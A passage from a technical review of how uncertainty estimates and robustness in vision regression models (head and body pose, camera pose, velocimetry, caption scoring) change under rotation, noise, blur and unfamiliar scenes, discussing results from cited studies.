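where μ is the mean direction, κ is the concentration and I₀(κ), a Bessel function, makes the total probability 1. When κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. When κ is large, the distribution is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/κ, so κ = 100 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°.

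Prokudin, Gehler and Nowozin (2018), in *Deep Directional Statistics*, trained networks to output both μ and κ for each picture by minimizing

ln(2π I₀(κ)) − κ cos(φ − μ)

A large κ lowers this loss when the error is small and raises it when the error is large, much as a small variance does for a Gaussian output. A single von Mises distribution has only one peak, so the researchers used a weighted mixture of several for blurred images in which a person's head might be facing left or right.

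The benefit of a mixture over a single distribution depended on the images. On clear images of heads from one meeting room, all the methods did about equally well. On partly hidden heads in low-resolution surveillance video, a mixture reduced the average error from 5.5° to 4.2° and raised the average log-likelihood from 0.70 to 1.87, so the typical density at the true angle was about three times higher. On a second surveillance dataset, the average error was about 23° with either, and the log-likelihoods, −0.57 and −0.50, differed by about as much as their standard errors, although Prokudin and colleagues report a clear improvement there too.

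Prokudin and colleagues then tested 12 kinds of everyday object, such as cars and chairs. Predicting κ separately for each picture, instead of using one constant, raised the average log-likelihood from −0.07 to 1.17, although the log-likelihood fell for bicycles and motorbikes. They found that some of the remaining failures were confident errors of 180°, about the worst an angle regressor can make, in which the model mistook an object's head for its tail.

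The training sets contained the same kinds of degraded images as the test sets, so the network could learn how blur and occlusion affect the error and adjust κ accordingly. The results are therefore weaker evidence about degradations absent from training. Newer models, such as the flow-matching model that Jin and colleagues tested on mugs in 2025, extend predictions with several peaks to full 3D orientation.

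### Upside-down people

Many systems estimate 3D body pose with two networks. The first finds the joints in the image, and the second "lifts" these 2D points to 3D. Melnyk, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting*, tested the second network by rotating the 2D points through random angles. Rotating points rather than pixels avoids resampling and empty corners. For a standard lifting network trained on mostly upright people, the average error per joint rose from 62.9 to 209.6 mm.

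The researchers also tested FMPose, which returns several possible poses for each person. Rotation raised the average error from 41.7 to 174.1 mm, even counting only the pose closest to the truth, which a user could not pick out. The set of poses serves as the model's uncertainty estimate, but for rotated people it usually contained no pose close to the correct one.

On two real video sequences of handstands and cartwheels, the standard network's error was 155.3 mm even with the correct 2D joints as input. Melnyk and colleagues supplied the correct joints because their joint detector did poorly on these videos, so a complete system would probably do worse.

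Older image-based studies found that turning the person upright first can help a great deal. *In-Bed Pose Estimation* reported this in 2017 for people lying in different directions in a bed. *Video Motion Capture from the Part Confidence Maps of Multi-Camera Images* (2019) describes a system that rotates each frame according to the tilt of the person's trunk in the previous one. The rotation cut the lower-body error from 96.0 to 43.4 mm for a handstand and from 81.7 to 48.5 mm for a cartwheel, but only from 57.4 to 51.4 mm for break dancing. The researchers attribute the difference to the axis of the movement. Rotating a frame cannot undo a spin about a vertical axis, which turns a different side of the body toward the camera.

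Turning a body can also hide some of its parts behind others. *PoseExaminer* (2023) found that PARE, a network that estimates body pose and shape, was sensitive to camera tilt and made large errors when a person's orientation caused this self-occlusion. Occlusion therefore causes some of the errors that seem to come from rotation.

### Sideways photographs

Phones often store a portrait photo sideways, with a tag that tells viewing software how to turn it upright. A network that reads only the pixels receives the photo sideways. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, studied five large models that estimate camera poses from a set of photos and found that the standard software for four of them ignores the tag.

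Each model received sets of 12 photos, with three photos in each set turned sideways. The relative camera poses were scored from 0 to 1 after correcting for the known rotation. VGGT-Ω was the most robust model, losing 0.03 from 0.96, while Depth Anything 3 lost 0.36 from 0.88. In four scenes of a benchmark that already contained sideways photos, Depth Anything 3 scored 0.02 on camera pairs with at least one such photo, compared with 0.75 once the photos were upright.

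Depth Anything 3's confidence was a poor indicator of this near-total failure. A rotated photo had a lower average confidence than an upright photo from the same set in 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For MapAnything, another model that lost much of its accuracy, the figure was 62%. However, these confidence scores are averages over pixels, and a model may estimate depth well while getting the camera's pose wrong.

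### Searching for the right orientation

One remedy is to run the unchanged network on several rotations of the image and keep the answer with the highest confidence. *Fitness Done Right* (2019) describes an exercise-correction system that uses this method to recognize people in a plank position, though it doubles the processing time. The method assumes that the network's confidence is highest when the image is upright.

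*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (Li, Armstrong and Xu, 2026) shows what happens when that assumption fails. The model is a forest of three decision trees, not a convolutional network. Each node sends the image left or right according to a weighted sum of its pixels, and linear models make the prediction from the pixels. The researchers smoothed the weights across neighbouring pixels, kept only the 256 most important of the 784, and required one pixel to dominate each decision.

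They trained the forest on 60,000 upright handwritten digits to estimate the length of each digit's outline, then tested it on 10,000 digits at seven angles. The search tried five rotations between −40° and 40°. It kept the one for which the picture lay farthest from the trees' decision boundaries, added up along its path. The table gives the average errors in pixel edges. (Li and colleagues divide all lengths by 100.)

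| Rotation of the digit | −60° | −40° | −20° | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single linear model | 17.4 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Forest | 14.6 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Forest with orientation search | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 14.2 |

The search helped at 40° and 60° but nearly doubled the error on upright digits, and it slightly increased the average error over the seven angles. On upright digits, picking a rotation at random would have given an error of about 10.2, judging by the forest's errors at the five candidate angles. Choosing by confidence gave 11.1, so the score was no better than chance for these digits. One possible reason is that the score is a sum, so a rotation that sends the image down a longer path through the trees can score higher without being more reliable.

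Only the forest was more accurate than the linear model at every angle, but its advantage shrank from 3.4 edges on upright digits to 0.9 at 60°. Part of the increase in error may also come from the labels. Li and colleagues measured the outline by counting horizontal and vertical pixel edges on the upright digit, and reused that count for the rotated versions. An upright bar of 20 × 3 px has 46 such edges, but the same bar rotated by 40° has about 65. A model that correctly counted the edges of a rotated digit would therefore be marked wrong. All the results come from a single training run.

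The researchers suggest changing the orientation only when the gain in confidence exceeds a threshold. This makes sense where most pictures are upright, because even a low rate of false corrections can spoil more pictures than are fixed. Shi and Gong tested two classifiers that detect a photo's orientation, which fixed at least 95% of the rotated photos but also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones. If 20 of 1,000 photos are sideways, a classifier that fixes 97% of them and turns 4% of the upright ones corrects about 19 photos and spoils about 39. About twice as many photos are then wrong as before.

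A network that estimates the direction of gravity did better. It left all 407 upright photos unrotated and corrected 97% of the photos that Shi and Gong had turned sideways, but only 15% of upside-down photos.

### Rotated training images and equivariant layers

Instead of correcting each picture, engineers can make the network itself handle rotation. The simplest way is to rotate the training examples at random, along with any labels that should turn. Another is to use equivariant layers, which apply turned copies of each filter and keep track of which copy produced which output. A third option, canonicalization, uses a fixed rule to turn every input to a standard orientation and then turns the answer back. Melnyk and colleagues compared all three on body pose, using the line from pelvis to neck as the upright direction for canonicalization:

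| Lifting network | Original poses (mm) | Rotated poses (mm) | Handstands and cartwheels (mm) | Time per pose (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62.9 | 209.6 | 155.3 | 0.39 |
| Standard, rotated training poses | 64.2 | 64.3 | 114.3 | 0.39 |
| Standard, canonicalization | 63.6 | 63.6 | 122.3 | 0.92 |
| Equivariant (VN-Transformer) | 76.1 | 76.1 | 171.2 | 4.28 |
| Equivariant (GotenNet) | 75.9 | 75.9 | 160.1 | 14.38 |

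Training on rotated poses removed nearly all of the damage from rotation. It tripled the training time per epoch but added nothing to the time per pose. Each of the two equivariant networks had an error that was constant across angles, as its design guarantees, but the error was higher, and on the handstands and cartwheels they did no better than the standard network. Canonicalization gives the same guarantee without that loss of accuracy, so the guarantee does not explain why the equivariant networks were less accurate. Canonicalization needs a reliable upright direction, which a body has but many objects lack.

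Equivariance also allows a check that needs no labels. An engineer can rotate the input, rotate the new prediction back and compare it with the original prediction. A large difference means at least one of the two is wrong, but a small difference is little evidence that they are accurate. GotenNet passes this check perfectly even though its average error is 75.9 mm.

Building rotation invariance into a network can make it less robust to other perturbations. *S2P-Net* (Heruth, 2026) describes a small classifier for industrial parts that samples an image along rings around its centre. Rotating the part shifts the values along each ring, and the classifier uses only the magnitudes of their Fourier coefficients, which the shift does not change. But covering a short arc of a ring changes all of its coefficients. Averaged over occlusions of increasing size, two versions of this classifier were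 54.5% and 63.3% accurate, compared with 76.7% for a plain convolutional network. All three were trained on rotated images. A keypoint or angle regressor could not use these features on their own, because they discard the part's orientation.

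## Noise, blur and human pose

Unlike rotation, noise and blur do not change the correct answer. Noise adds brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, while blur reduces them, and many of a network's early filters respond to these differences.

### How noise spreads through a network

An edge filter amplifies independent pixel noise, whereas an averaging filter damps it. Without noise, the 3×3 edge filter from the rotation example outputs 30 where the brightness rises by 10 grey levels and 0 on a flat grey wall. If the camera adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, the filter's outputs on the wall have a standard deviation of 24.5. About one in nine of these outputs exceeds 30, so the later layers receive many false edges as strong as the real one.

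Batch normalization causes another problem. In training, it rescales each feature using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In use, it applies a stored mean m and variance v from training:

z = γ(a − m) / √v + β

Here a is the feature, and γ and β are learned constants. Suppose the edge feature has a standard deviation of 10 on the training images. The noise raises this to √(100 + 600), or about 26.5, but the layer still divides by 10, so its outputs are 2.6 times as spread out as in training. Recomputing m and v on noisy images can restore the scale, but it doesn't make the real edge easier to find, because dividing by 26.5 shrinks the edge along with the noise.

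### How blur removes detail

Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ reduces the contrast of a striped pattern that repeats every p pixels by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 px preserves 95% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 40 px, but less than 1% in stripes that repeat every 4 px. The same blur reduces the edge filter's output at the 10-level edge from 30 to about 11. Batch normalization still divides by the larger standard deviation from training, so the normalized features vary less than those the next layer was trained on. Kang and colleagues measured this reduction when they blurred the faces in their age-estimation test.

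A network can average out some noise by combining many pixels, but it has no comparable way to undo a strong blur. If the 4 px stripes have a contrast of 50 grey levels, the blur reduces it to about 0.4, and rounding to whole grey levels erases most of what remains.

### Predicted variance at a new noise level

The Gaussian head's uncertainty rose steeply in the noisy squares test, but nothing in its training required this. A position regressor trained on images with a noise level of 5 might have a typical error of 1 px at that level. Many different Gaussian heads could predict σ = 1 px there and have the same training loss. If the error grows to 4 px at a noise level of 20, one head might raise σ to 4 px, another might keep it at 1 px, and a third might reduce it to 0.25 px. Training at a single noise level does not favor the first head over the other two.

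### Sixty pose models and ten corruptions

Human pose estimation is sensitive to lost detail because a wrist or an ankle may be only a few pixels wide. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PoseBench*, tested 60 models from 15 methods that locate the joints of people or animals in a single photograph. The models had learned from the original, uncorrupted training sets. The researchers then corrupted the test photographs in ten ways:

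- blur and noise: motion blur, Gaussian noise, and impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white
- compression and colour loss: pixelation, JPEG compression and fewer colour levels
- lighting: too bright, too dark or too little contrast
- masks: black rectangles over parts of the image

Each corruption had five severities. Impulse noise, for example, replaced between 3% and 27% of the pixels.

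The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds each body and places its joints close to the labels. To measure robustness, Ma and colleagues divided the mAP on corrupted images by the mAP on clean ones and averaged over the five severities. For example, a model whose mAP falls from 80 to 60 retains 75%.

On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the most robust model was ViTPose with its largest transformer, ViT-H. Its mAP fell from 78.8 on clean images to an average of 65.0 on corrupted ones. The mAP of SimpleBaseline, which uses a ResNet-50 convolutional network, fell from 71.8 to 52.3. The models retained between 65% and 82% of their clean-image mAP, and those that were more accurate on clean images generally retained a larger share.

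The table gives the percentage of clean mAP that a weaker and a stronger model retained on people (COCO) and on animals (AP10K).

| Corruption | People, SimpleBaseline | People, ViTPose-H | Animals, SimpleBaseline | Animals, ViTPose-L |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion blur | 55 | 59 | 69 | 86 |
| Gaussian noise | 65 | 82 | 61 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 66 | 83 | 61 | 81 |
| Pixelation | 78 | 88 | 94 | 97 |
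| JPEG compression | 74 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Fewer colours | 80 | 88 | 77 | 87 |
| Brightness | 93 | 97 | 89 | 98 |
| Darkness | 68 | 76 | 61 | 79 |
| Low contrast | 67 | 82 | 43 | 77 |
| Masks | 82 | 85 | 84 | 87 |

Motion blur did the most damage on COCO and brightness the least. For animals, low contrast was the worst corruption. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because an animal's coat often resembles its surroundings, so the two are hard to tell apart when contrast drops.

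Larger models were much more robust to noise but hardly more robust to motion blur. From the smallest ViTPose model to the largest, the share retained rose from 72% to 82% under Gaussian noise, but only from 57% to 59% under motion blur. This may be because a better network can combine more evidence to overcome noise but cannot recover detail that blur has removed.

The damage also depends on the photographs. On OCHuman, a dataset of people who heavily overlap one another, the tested models retained 91% to 93% of their mAP under motion blur and about 99% with masks. Ma and colleagues think that additional blur and masks matter less when the people already hide one another. The size of the people may matter too, because motion blur had the same radius in pixels on every dataset. A 20 px blur can make a small figure in the background unrecognizable while leaving the limbs of a large one distinct.

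Models that search the whole image for joints and then group them into people did worse on corrupted images than models that process one person at a time. With the same HRNet-W32 network, they retained about 65% of their mAP on COCO, compared with 75% for the person-by-person version. The person-by-person version first needs a detector to find each person, and Ma and colleagues do not describe running that detector on the corrupted images. If the detector ran on clean images, the comparison favours the person-by-person version.

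### Masks and the choice of output

Ma and colleagues conclude that direct regression is the most robust to masking. They compare ViTPose, which outputs heatmaps, with Poseur, which regresses joint coordinates directly. Poseur with a ViT-B network retained 89% of its mAP on masked images, compared with 85% for the two largest ViTPose models. They attribute this to direct regression's better use of context from the whole image, which helps to locate a hidden joint.

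The full results support a narrower conclusion. Four of the methods have a version with the same ResNet-50 network, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the output:

| Method | Output | Clean mAP | Retained, blur and noise | Retained, masks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleBaseline | Heatmap | 71.8 | 61.9% | 82.2% |
| SimCC | Classification | 72.1 | 61.0% | 82.1% |
| Poseur | Regression | 74.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
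| PRTR | Regression | 67.3 | 56.5% | 80.6% |

SimCC is a classification method that divides the horizontal and vertical axes into narrow bins and chooses one bin on each. With masks, the heatmap, classification and Poseur results are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, and PRTR, the other regression method, is slightly worse. Poseur has a clear advantage only with larger networks, so the advantage may come from how Poseur combines features or trains rather than from regression itself. The results still show that a direct regressor is not necessarily more fragile than a heatmap network when part of a body is missing.

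The masks are also a mild form of occlusion. They are blank patches, and on COCO they measured only between 5 and 25 px.

### Pre-training, resolution and post-processing

In *PoseBench*, pre-training and post-processing have small measured effects on robustness, although the paper's summary says they improve it significantly. Training ViTPose on three further datasets of people raised its mAP on corrupted COCO images from 59.5 to 60.9. The score on clean images rose slightly more, from 75.8 to 77.5, so the model still kept 78.6% of its clean score on corrupted images. Training on a mixture that included animals and whole-body labels raised that share to 78.9%.

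Similarly, two common methods for reading joint positions more precisely from heatmaps added about half a point to one point of mAP on both clean and corrupted images, but barely changed the share of clean mAP retained under corruption. Enlarging SimpleBaseline's input from 256 × 192 to 384 × 288 px raised its clean mAP from 71.8 to 73.1 but lowered its corrupted mAP from 52.3 to 51.2.

The newest of the 15 methods date from 2022, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. *PoseBench* measures only accuracy, so it cannot show whether a model's uncertainty rises with its error. Studies from 2025 and 2026 address that question on other image tasks.

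### Uncertainty in measurements of fluid motion

In particle image velocimetry, researchers measure how a fluid moves by adding tiny particles to it, taking two pictures a moment apart and estimating how far the particles travelled. *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to estimate the uncertainty of a neural network that does this.

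The "multiple models" method runs four networks and measures their disagreement. "Multiple transforms" runs one network on the images rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, rotates the predictions back and measures how much they differ. This difference, which is also a check for rotation equivariance, serves as the uncertainty estimate. The third method trains a separate uncertainty network with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the same loss used for a Gaussian head. Its inputs are the images and the estimated motion, and its output is a standard deviation.

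Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 5 or 10, or Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 or 5. Each cell below gives the coverage, then the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error.

| Corruption | Multiple models | Multiple transforms | Uncertainty network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No noise | 0.67, 0.49 | 0.77, 0.47 | 0.90, 0.73 |
| Noise, variance 5 | 0.68, 0.49 | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.86, 0.51 |
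| Noise, variance 10 | 0.70, 0.37 | 0.79, 0.43 | 0.83, 0.28 |
| No blur | 1.00, 0.82 | 1.00, 0.38 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| Blur 2.5 | 1.00, 0.69 | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.54 |
| Blur 5 | 1.00, −0.33 | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.20 |

The uncertainty network ranked errors best of the three methods on clean images, but it lost most of that ability as the noise increased and was the worst at the highest noise level. Multiple transforms had the best correlation at that level, 0.43 compared with 0.28, and its coverage barely changed as the noise increased.

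Under strong blur, coverage stayed near 100% but the correlations fell sharply. The intervals were wide enough to contain almost every error, but their widths no longer indicated which errors were large. For multiple models the correlation became negative, so discarding the most uncertain measurements would tend to remove the more accurate ones. The blur probably merged the particles. If a particle is a Gaussian spot with a standard deviation of 1 px, a 5 px blur reduces its peak to 1/26 of its original height and spreads it over its neighbours.

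The "no noise" and "no blur" rows of the table should agree, because Wang and colleagues describe both as results for all the test images without corruption. Yet the coverage of multiple models is 0.67 in one row and 1.00 in the other. Comparisons within each half of the table are therefore safer than comparisons between noise and blur.

The target for coverage is also unclear. The text describes intervals of ±2σ, which should cover about 95% of Gaussian errors, but the formula counts errors smaller than σ, which should be about 68% of them. Multiple models had a coverage of 0.67 on clean images, which is almost perfect calibration by the formula but badly overconfident by the text. The highest noise level may also have been mild. If the variance is in squared grey levels, 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 3.2 grey levels.

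Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on unfamiliar images from two film scenes in the Sintel benchmark. The uncertainty network's coverage fell to 5% and 12%, compared with 57% and 67% for multiple models, because its standard deviations were far too small. In the first scene, they still tended to be larger for worse estimates, and their correlation with the error was 0.66, the highest of the three methods.

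### Matching errors that follow the direction of blur

Image matching finds the point in one photograph that shows the same thing as a given point in another. Many systems first choose a cell on a coarse grid and then search a small window around it for the exact position. In *Semi-Dense Matching Uncertainty Is Not Just Local Confidence*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the horizontal and vertical position errors separately and drew them as an ellipse around each match.

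When they blurred the second photograph horizontally, the ellipses stretched mainly horizontally, and vertical blur stretched them vertically. They show this in example images but report no measurements. It probably happens because the method starts from the matching scores at different positions in the window. Horizontal blur makes neighbouring positions in a row look alike, so their scores become similar and the range of plausible positions widens in that direction. A heatmap for human joints might respond less clearly to blur, because engineers usually train it to reproduce a spot of fixed width around each joint.

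The scores in the window cannot reveal that the system chose the wrong cell. Uncertainty from the window alone never predicted errors above roughly 10 px, even when the match was on the wrong part of the building. Hoang and colleagues therefore combined two error distributions for each direction:

p(r) = (1 − α) Lap(r | s₁) + α Lap(r | s₂)

Here r is the error and α is the weight given to a wrong cell. Lap is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The small scale s₁ describes errors within the window, and the large scale s₂ describes errors from choosing the wrong cell. With s₁ = 1 px, s₂ = 50 px and α = 0.05, the probability of an error above 8 px is about 4.3%, compared with 0.03% for the window alone.

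Hoang and colleagues fitted the combined method's nine adjustable parameters on 200 image pairs, without retraining the matching network. On a separate set of images, the method raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual error from 0.24 to 0.36. This matters for blur because strong blur can make the system choose the wrong cell, an error that a wider ellipse inside the window would not cover.

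### Caption scores that become more certain under heavy blur

Learned intervals can respond very differently. In *BEiTScore++*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) trained a transformer on human ratings to score how well a caption describes an image, from 0 to 1. The network returns a median score and several prediction intervals. The researchers then adjusted the intervals on separate data to bring their coverage closer to 90%.

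The blur test used 3,624 image and caption pairs. Many pairs with a human rating of zero were removed beforehand, because blurring an image might only make the network more certain that a bad caption was bad. At blur level 10, the median width of the 90% intervals rose from about 0.40 to 0.45. At level 20, the intervals became narrower, although their widths varied much more from image to image. The average score fell as the blur increased.

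Gomes and colleagues attribute the narrowing to images so distorted that the network became confident the caption did not match. That confidence is reasonable only if the score is meant to describe the blurred image. "A dog on a beach" is still a correct caption for an out-of-focus photograph of a dog on a beach, and the blur is no evidence against it.

The network's design allows intervals to narrow but does not force them to. It finds each lower bound by multiplying the median by fractions between 0 and 1, so if the median is 0.1, the lower part of the interval can be at most 0.1 wide. The upper part could still reach almost to 1, so the network must also have predicted a small upper part for the blurred images. Many captions in the original test data had a rating of zero. If the training data were similar, the network may have learned that low scores usually come with little uncertainty.

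The spread in the squares test rose and fell similarly, and both patterns make a threshold on uncertainty unreliable in the same way. In the caption test, though, the network's predictions moved towards a low score, which was not necessarily the mean training label.

Salt-and-pepper noise, JPEG compression, random patches and warping had smaller effects, increasing the average interval width by 0.01 to 0.03, and changes in contrast left it about the same. Gomes and colleagues judged the effect of blur from the plotted distributions without a formal test. The widths do not show whether the intervals still contained the human ratings.

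### What training on noisy images repairs

None of these estimators tracked the error at every strength of corruption. In the velocimetry test, the disagreement between rotated copies was the most robust to noise, keeping most of its modest correlation with the error up to a variance of 10. The four separate networks kept theirs up to a variance of 5, by which point the uncertainty network had lost much of its advantage. Under blur, the four networks still ranked errors well at a standard deviation of 2.5 but failed at 5. These limits are specific to the images and networks tested, so an engineer would need to measure them again for a new system. A separate sharpness check could then reject images beyond the limits, even when the network's own intervals are narrow.

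Training on corrupted images can make a pose network more accurate on such images. In *PoseBench*, Ma and colleagues retrained ViTPose with a ViT-B network using four sets of changes to the training images: blur and noise, compression and colour, lighting, and missing regions. With all four, the average mAP on corrupted images rose from 59.5 to 62.5, and the clean mAP stayed at 75.8.

Training with all four sets helped more on masked images than on blurred and noisy ones. It raised the mAP on masked images from 62.9 to 67.3, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost to masks. On blurred and noisy images, the mAP rose from 52.5 to 55.5, recovering about an eighth of the loss.

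Training with the blur and noise set alone raised the model's score on blur and noise to 53.8. That is about the same as with the sets for compression and colour changes (53.9) and lighting changes (53.7), and higher than with the missing regions set (53.1). The training corruptions may have been too mild, but Ma and colleagues list only their types, not their strengths.

In theory, training on noisy images should improve uncertainty estimates, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the training images cover many noise levels, the network makes larger errors on the noisier ones, so a Gaussian head can learn to predict a higher variance for them. It does not learn what to predict for noise above the highest training level. Training on noise may not be enough even within that range, since Nevin and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates were often wrong on the noisiest galaxy images,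 although the models had been trained on the same noise. They did not compare those models with ones trained on clean images, and *PoseBench* did not measure uncertainty, so neither study shows how much training on noise improves calibration.

The network also has to recognize how degraded each image is. Suppose half the training images are clean, with errors of 1 px, and half are degraded, with errors of 4 px. A Gaussian head that cannot tell them apart learns a standard deviation of √((1 + 16)/2), or about 2.9 px, for both, which is right on average but too large for the clean images and too small for the degraded ones. Noise is often easy to recognize from flat areas such as walls or sky. Blur can be harder, because a smooth object in focus may look much like a detailed one out of focus.

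## Camera localisation and steering in changed scenes

Two photographs of the same street, taken a month apart, can differ in light, parked cars and viewpoint. Despite these changes, a localisation system has to estimate where the camera was, and a steering network has to predict a steering angle. Both are regression tasks in which a confident error can send a vehicle the wrong way.

### Two ways to locate a camera

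In absolute pose regression, a network takes one photograph of a known place and returns the camera's position and orientation in that place's coordinate system. The first such network was PoseNet, from 2015. It outputs three numbers for the position x and four for the orientation, written as a quaternion q, and minimizes

‖x̂ − x‖ + β‖q̂ − q‖

The constant β sets how heavily an orientation error counts against a position error in metres.

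The alternative to regression is to match points in the photograph to points on a 3D map and compute the pose with a solver and RANSAC, much as in object pose estimation. If the photograph shows too little of the mapped area, the system finds too few matches and returns no pose, which warns the user that localisation has failed. A regressor lacks this warning because it returns a pose for any picture, even one of a different city.

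The regressor is fast and small. PoseNet takes about 5 ms per image and 50 MB of storage, whereas a map of point features can take gigabytes. However, engineers have to train a new network for each place.

### Dropout spread in PoseNet

Kendall and Cipolla (2015), in *Modelling Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Camera Relocalization*, added Monte Carlo dropout to PoseNet. They dropped half the units in a few late layers, because dropout after every convolutional layer made localisation about 10% worse. Only the last layers had to run repeatedly, so 40 passes took 5.4 ms. They measured uncertainty as the sum of the variances along the axes.

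The network was tested on Cambridge Landmarks, which has five outdoor scenes, and 7 Scenes, which has seven small indoor ones. Outdoors, the average of the scenes' median errors fell from 2.40 m and 6.76° to 1.96 m and 6.02°. Indoors, the orientation error fell from 10.4° to 9.8°, but the position error rose slightly, from 0.44 m to 0.47 m.

The error grew roughly in proportion to the spread for both position and orientation, but the same spread could go with a small error in one scene and a large one in another. Kendall and Cipolla therefore converted each spread to a percentile among the test images of the same scene. A percentile helps to rank images but no longer gives an error in metres. It also depends on the images used for comparison, so a dark image would look ordinary if all of them were dark.

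They looked at the images with the largest errors and uncertainties, and found strong occlusion, motion blur, and views from the edge of the scene or far from any training photograph. They did not vary one property of the images at a time. Because they picked images for which both values were large, these examples cannot show how often a bad estimate had low uncertainty.

The camera's distance in metres from the nearest training position explained little of the spread. The distance between the network's features for the test image and those for the most similar training image explained it much better in the one scene plotted. Some images had a larger spread than expected from this distance, including ones with heavy occlusion by vehicles or strong backlighting.

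In another test, Kendall and Cipolla gave each photograph to networks trained on different places and chose the network with the lowest uncertainty percentile. This identified the right place for 78% of photographs from four outdoor scenes and 52% from seven indoor scenes, compared with 25% and 14% by guessing. The uncertainty clearly responds to an unfamiliar place, but for about one in five outdoor photographs, a network trained elsewhere had the lowest percentile.

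### A Gaussian process in place of the output layer

Cai (2020), in *How Geometry Meets Learning in Pose Estimation*, replaced PoseNet's final layers with a Gaussian process, a model that makes predictions by comparing a new input with stored points. The resulting system, GPoseNet, measures the similarity between two feature vectors at distance d as

exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l is a learned length. The similarity is 0.61 at d = l and 0.01 at d = 3l. Far from all the stored points, the predicted variance returns to a fixed prior value, however confident the model is elsewhere. Comparing every image with the whole training set would be too slow, so GPoseNet learns a smaller set of representative points. It needs only one pass per image.

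This should prevent the collapse in uncertainty seen in the squares test, but only if unfamiliar images produce features unlike those of familiar ones. If the convolutional layers turn a new view into nearly the same features as an old one, the variance stays low.

GPoseNet did not clearly improve on dropout at recognizing places. For 78% of the photographs of King's College, the lowest uncertainty came from the King's College network, compared with 75% for Kendall and Cipolla's dropout system. For another 20%, it came from the Old Hospital network. This test does not measure whether an uncertainty in metres matches the error.

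GPoseNet's results are mixed compared with those of Bayesian PoseNet, although Cai describes it as more accurate overall. On the four outdoor scenes that both studies cover, GPoseNet's average errors were 4.6° in orientation and 2.1 m in position, compared with 6.3° and 1.9 m for Bayesian PoseNet. Indoors, GPoseNet was better on position and about equal on orientation.

### Why predictions stay near the training path

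Both systems can be wrong by metres when a camera leaves the route on which engineers collected the training images. Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, explain this from the form of the output layer. The predicted position is

x̂ = b + Σ αⱼcⱼ

where b is a constant, each cⱼ is a learned 3D vector, and the weights αⱼ depend on the image. If all the training positions lie on a straight line, the network can fit them with b on the line and every cⱼ parallel to it. Every prediction then lies on the line too, whatever the image shows.

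The researchers trained PoseNet and a later regressor, MapNet, on images from an upward escalator ride, then tested them on images from the neighbouring downward escalator, with the camera still facing up. Both networks placed the test camera on or close to the upward escalator. They made the same error when trained on a walk along some building façades and tested on images taken from slightly farther away. Active Search, a matching system, handled both cases.

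PoseNet's learned vectors did not all lie along the line, so the network could have represented positions beside the line. It still predicted positions on the line because it assigned the wrong weights to the new views.

Sattler and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, but their formula shows how uncertainty estimates could fail. Suppose every cⱼ is parallel to the training line and the test camera is 2 m to one side of it. Dropout in the layer before the output changes only the weights αⱼ, so every pass returns a point on the line, with no sideways spread despite the 2 m sideways error. An ensemble has the same problem if all its members learn this solution. A Gaussian head could also learn a sideways variance close to zero, since the training labels never varied in that direction.

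On more varied routes, the networks tended to place a new view near a training photograph that looked similar, much like image retrieval, which finds the most similar stored photograph and copies its pose. Reversion to the mean label would instead put the camera near the middle of the whole route. As baselines, Sattler and colleagues used DenseVLAD, a retrieval method with hand-designed features, and a version of it that interpolates between the poses of several retrieved photographs. The table gives median errors in metres and degrees.

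| System | King's College | Old Hospital | Shop Façade | St Mary's Church |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PoseNet | 1.92, 5.4° | 2.31, 5.4° | 1.46, 8.1° | 2.65, 8.5° |
| Bayesian PoseNet | 1.74, 4.1° | 2.57, 5.1° | 1.25, 7.5° | 2.11, 8.4° |
| GPoseNet | 1.61, 2.3° | 2.62, 3.9° | 1.14, 5.7° | 2.93, 6.5° |
| MapNet | 1.07, 1.9° | 1.94, 3.9° | 1.49, 4.2° | 2.00, 4.5° |
| Retrieval with interpolation | 1.48, 4.5° | 2.68, 4.6° | 0.90, 4.3° | 1.62, 6.1° |
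| Active Search | 0.42, 0.6° | 0.44, 1.0° | 0.12, 0.4° | 0.19, 0.5° |

At Shop Façade and St Mary's Church, retrieval located the camera more accurately than any of the four regressors in the table. No regressor in the wider comparison consistently beat the retrieval baselines. Two versions of MapNet did better than DenseVLAD on a 1.1 km driving route but much worse on a 9.6 km route.

More training images help, though not enough to close the gap. In a computer-generated version of Shop Façade, increasing the training set from 203 to 9,412 images cut MapNet's position error from 1.07 to 0.33 m. Active Search had an error of 0.01 m with the original 203. (Rendered images are unusually easy to match, because the light never changes and nobody walks past.)

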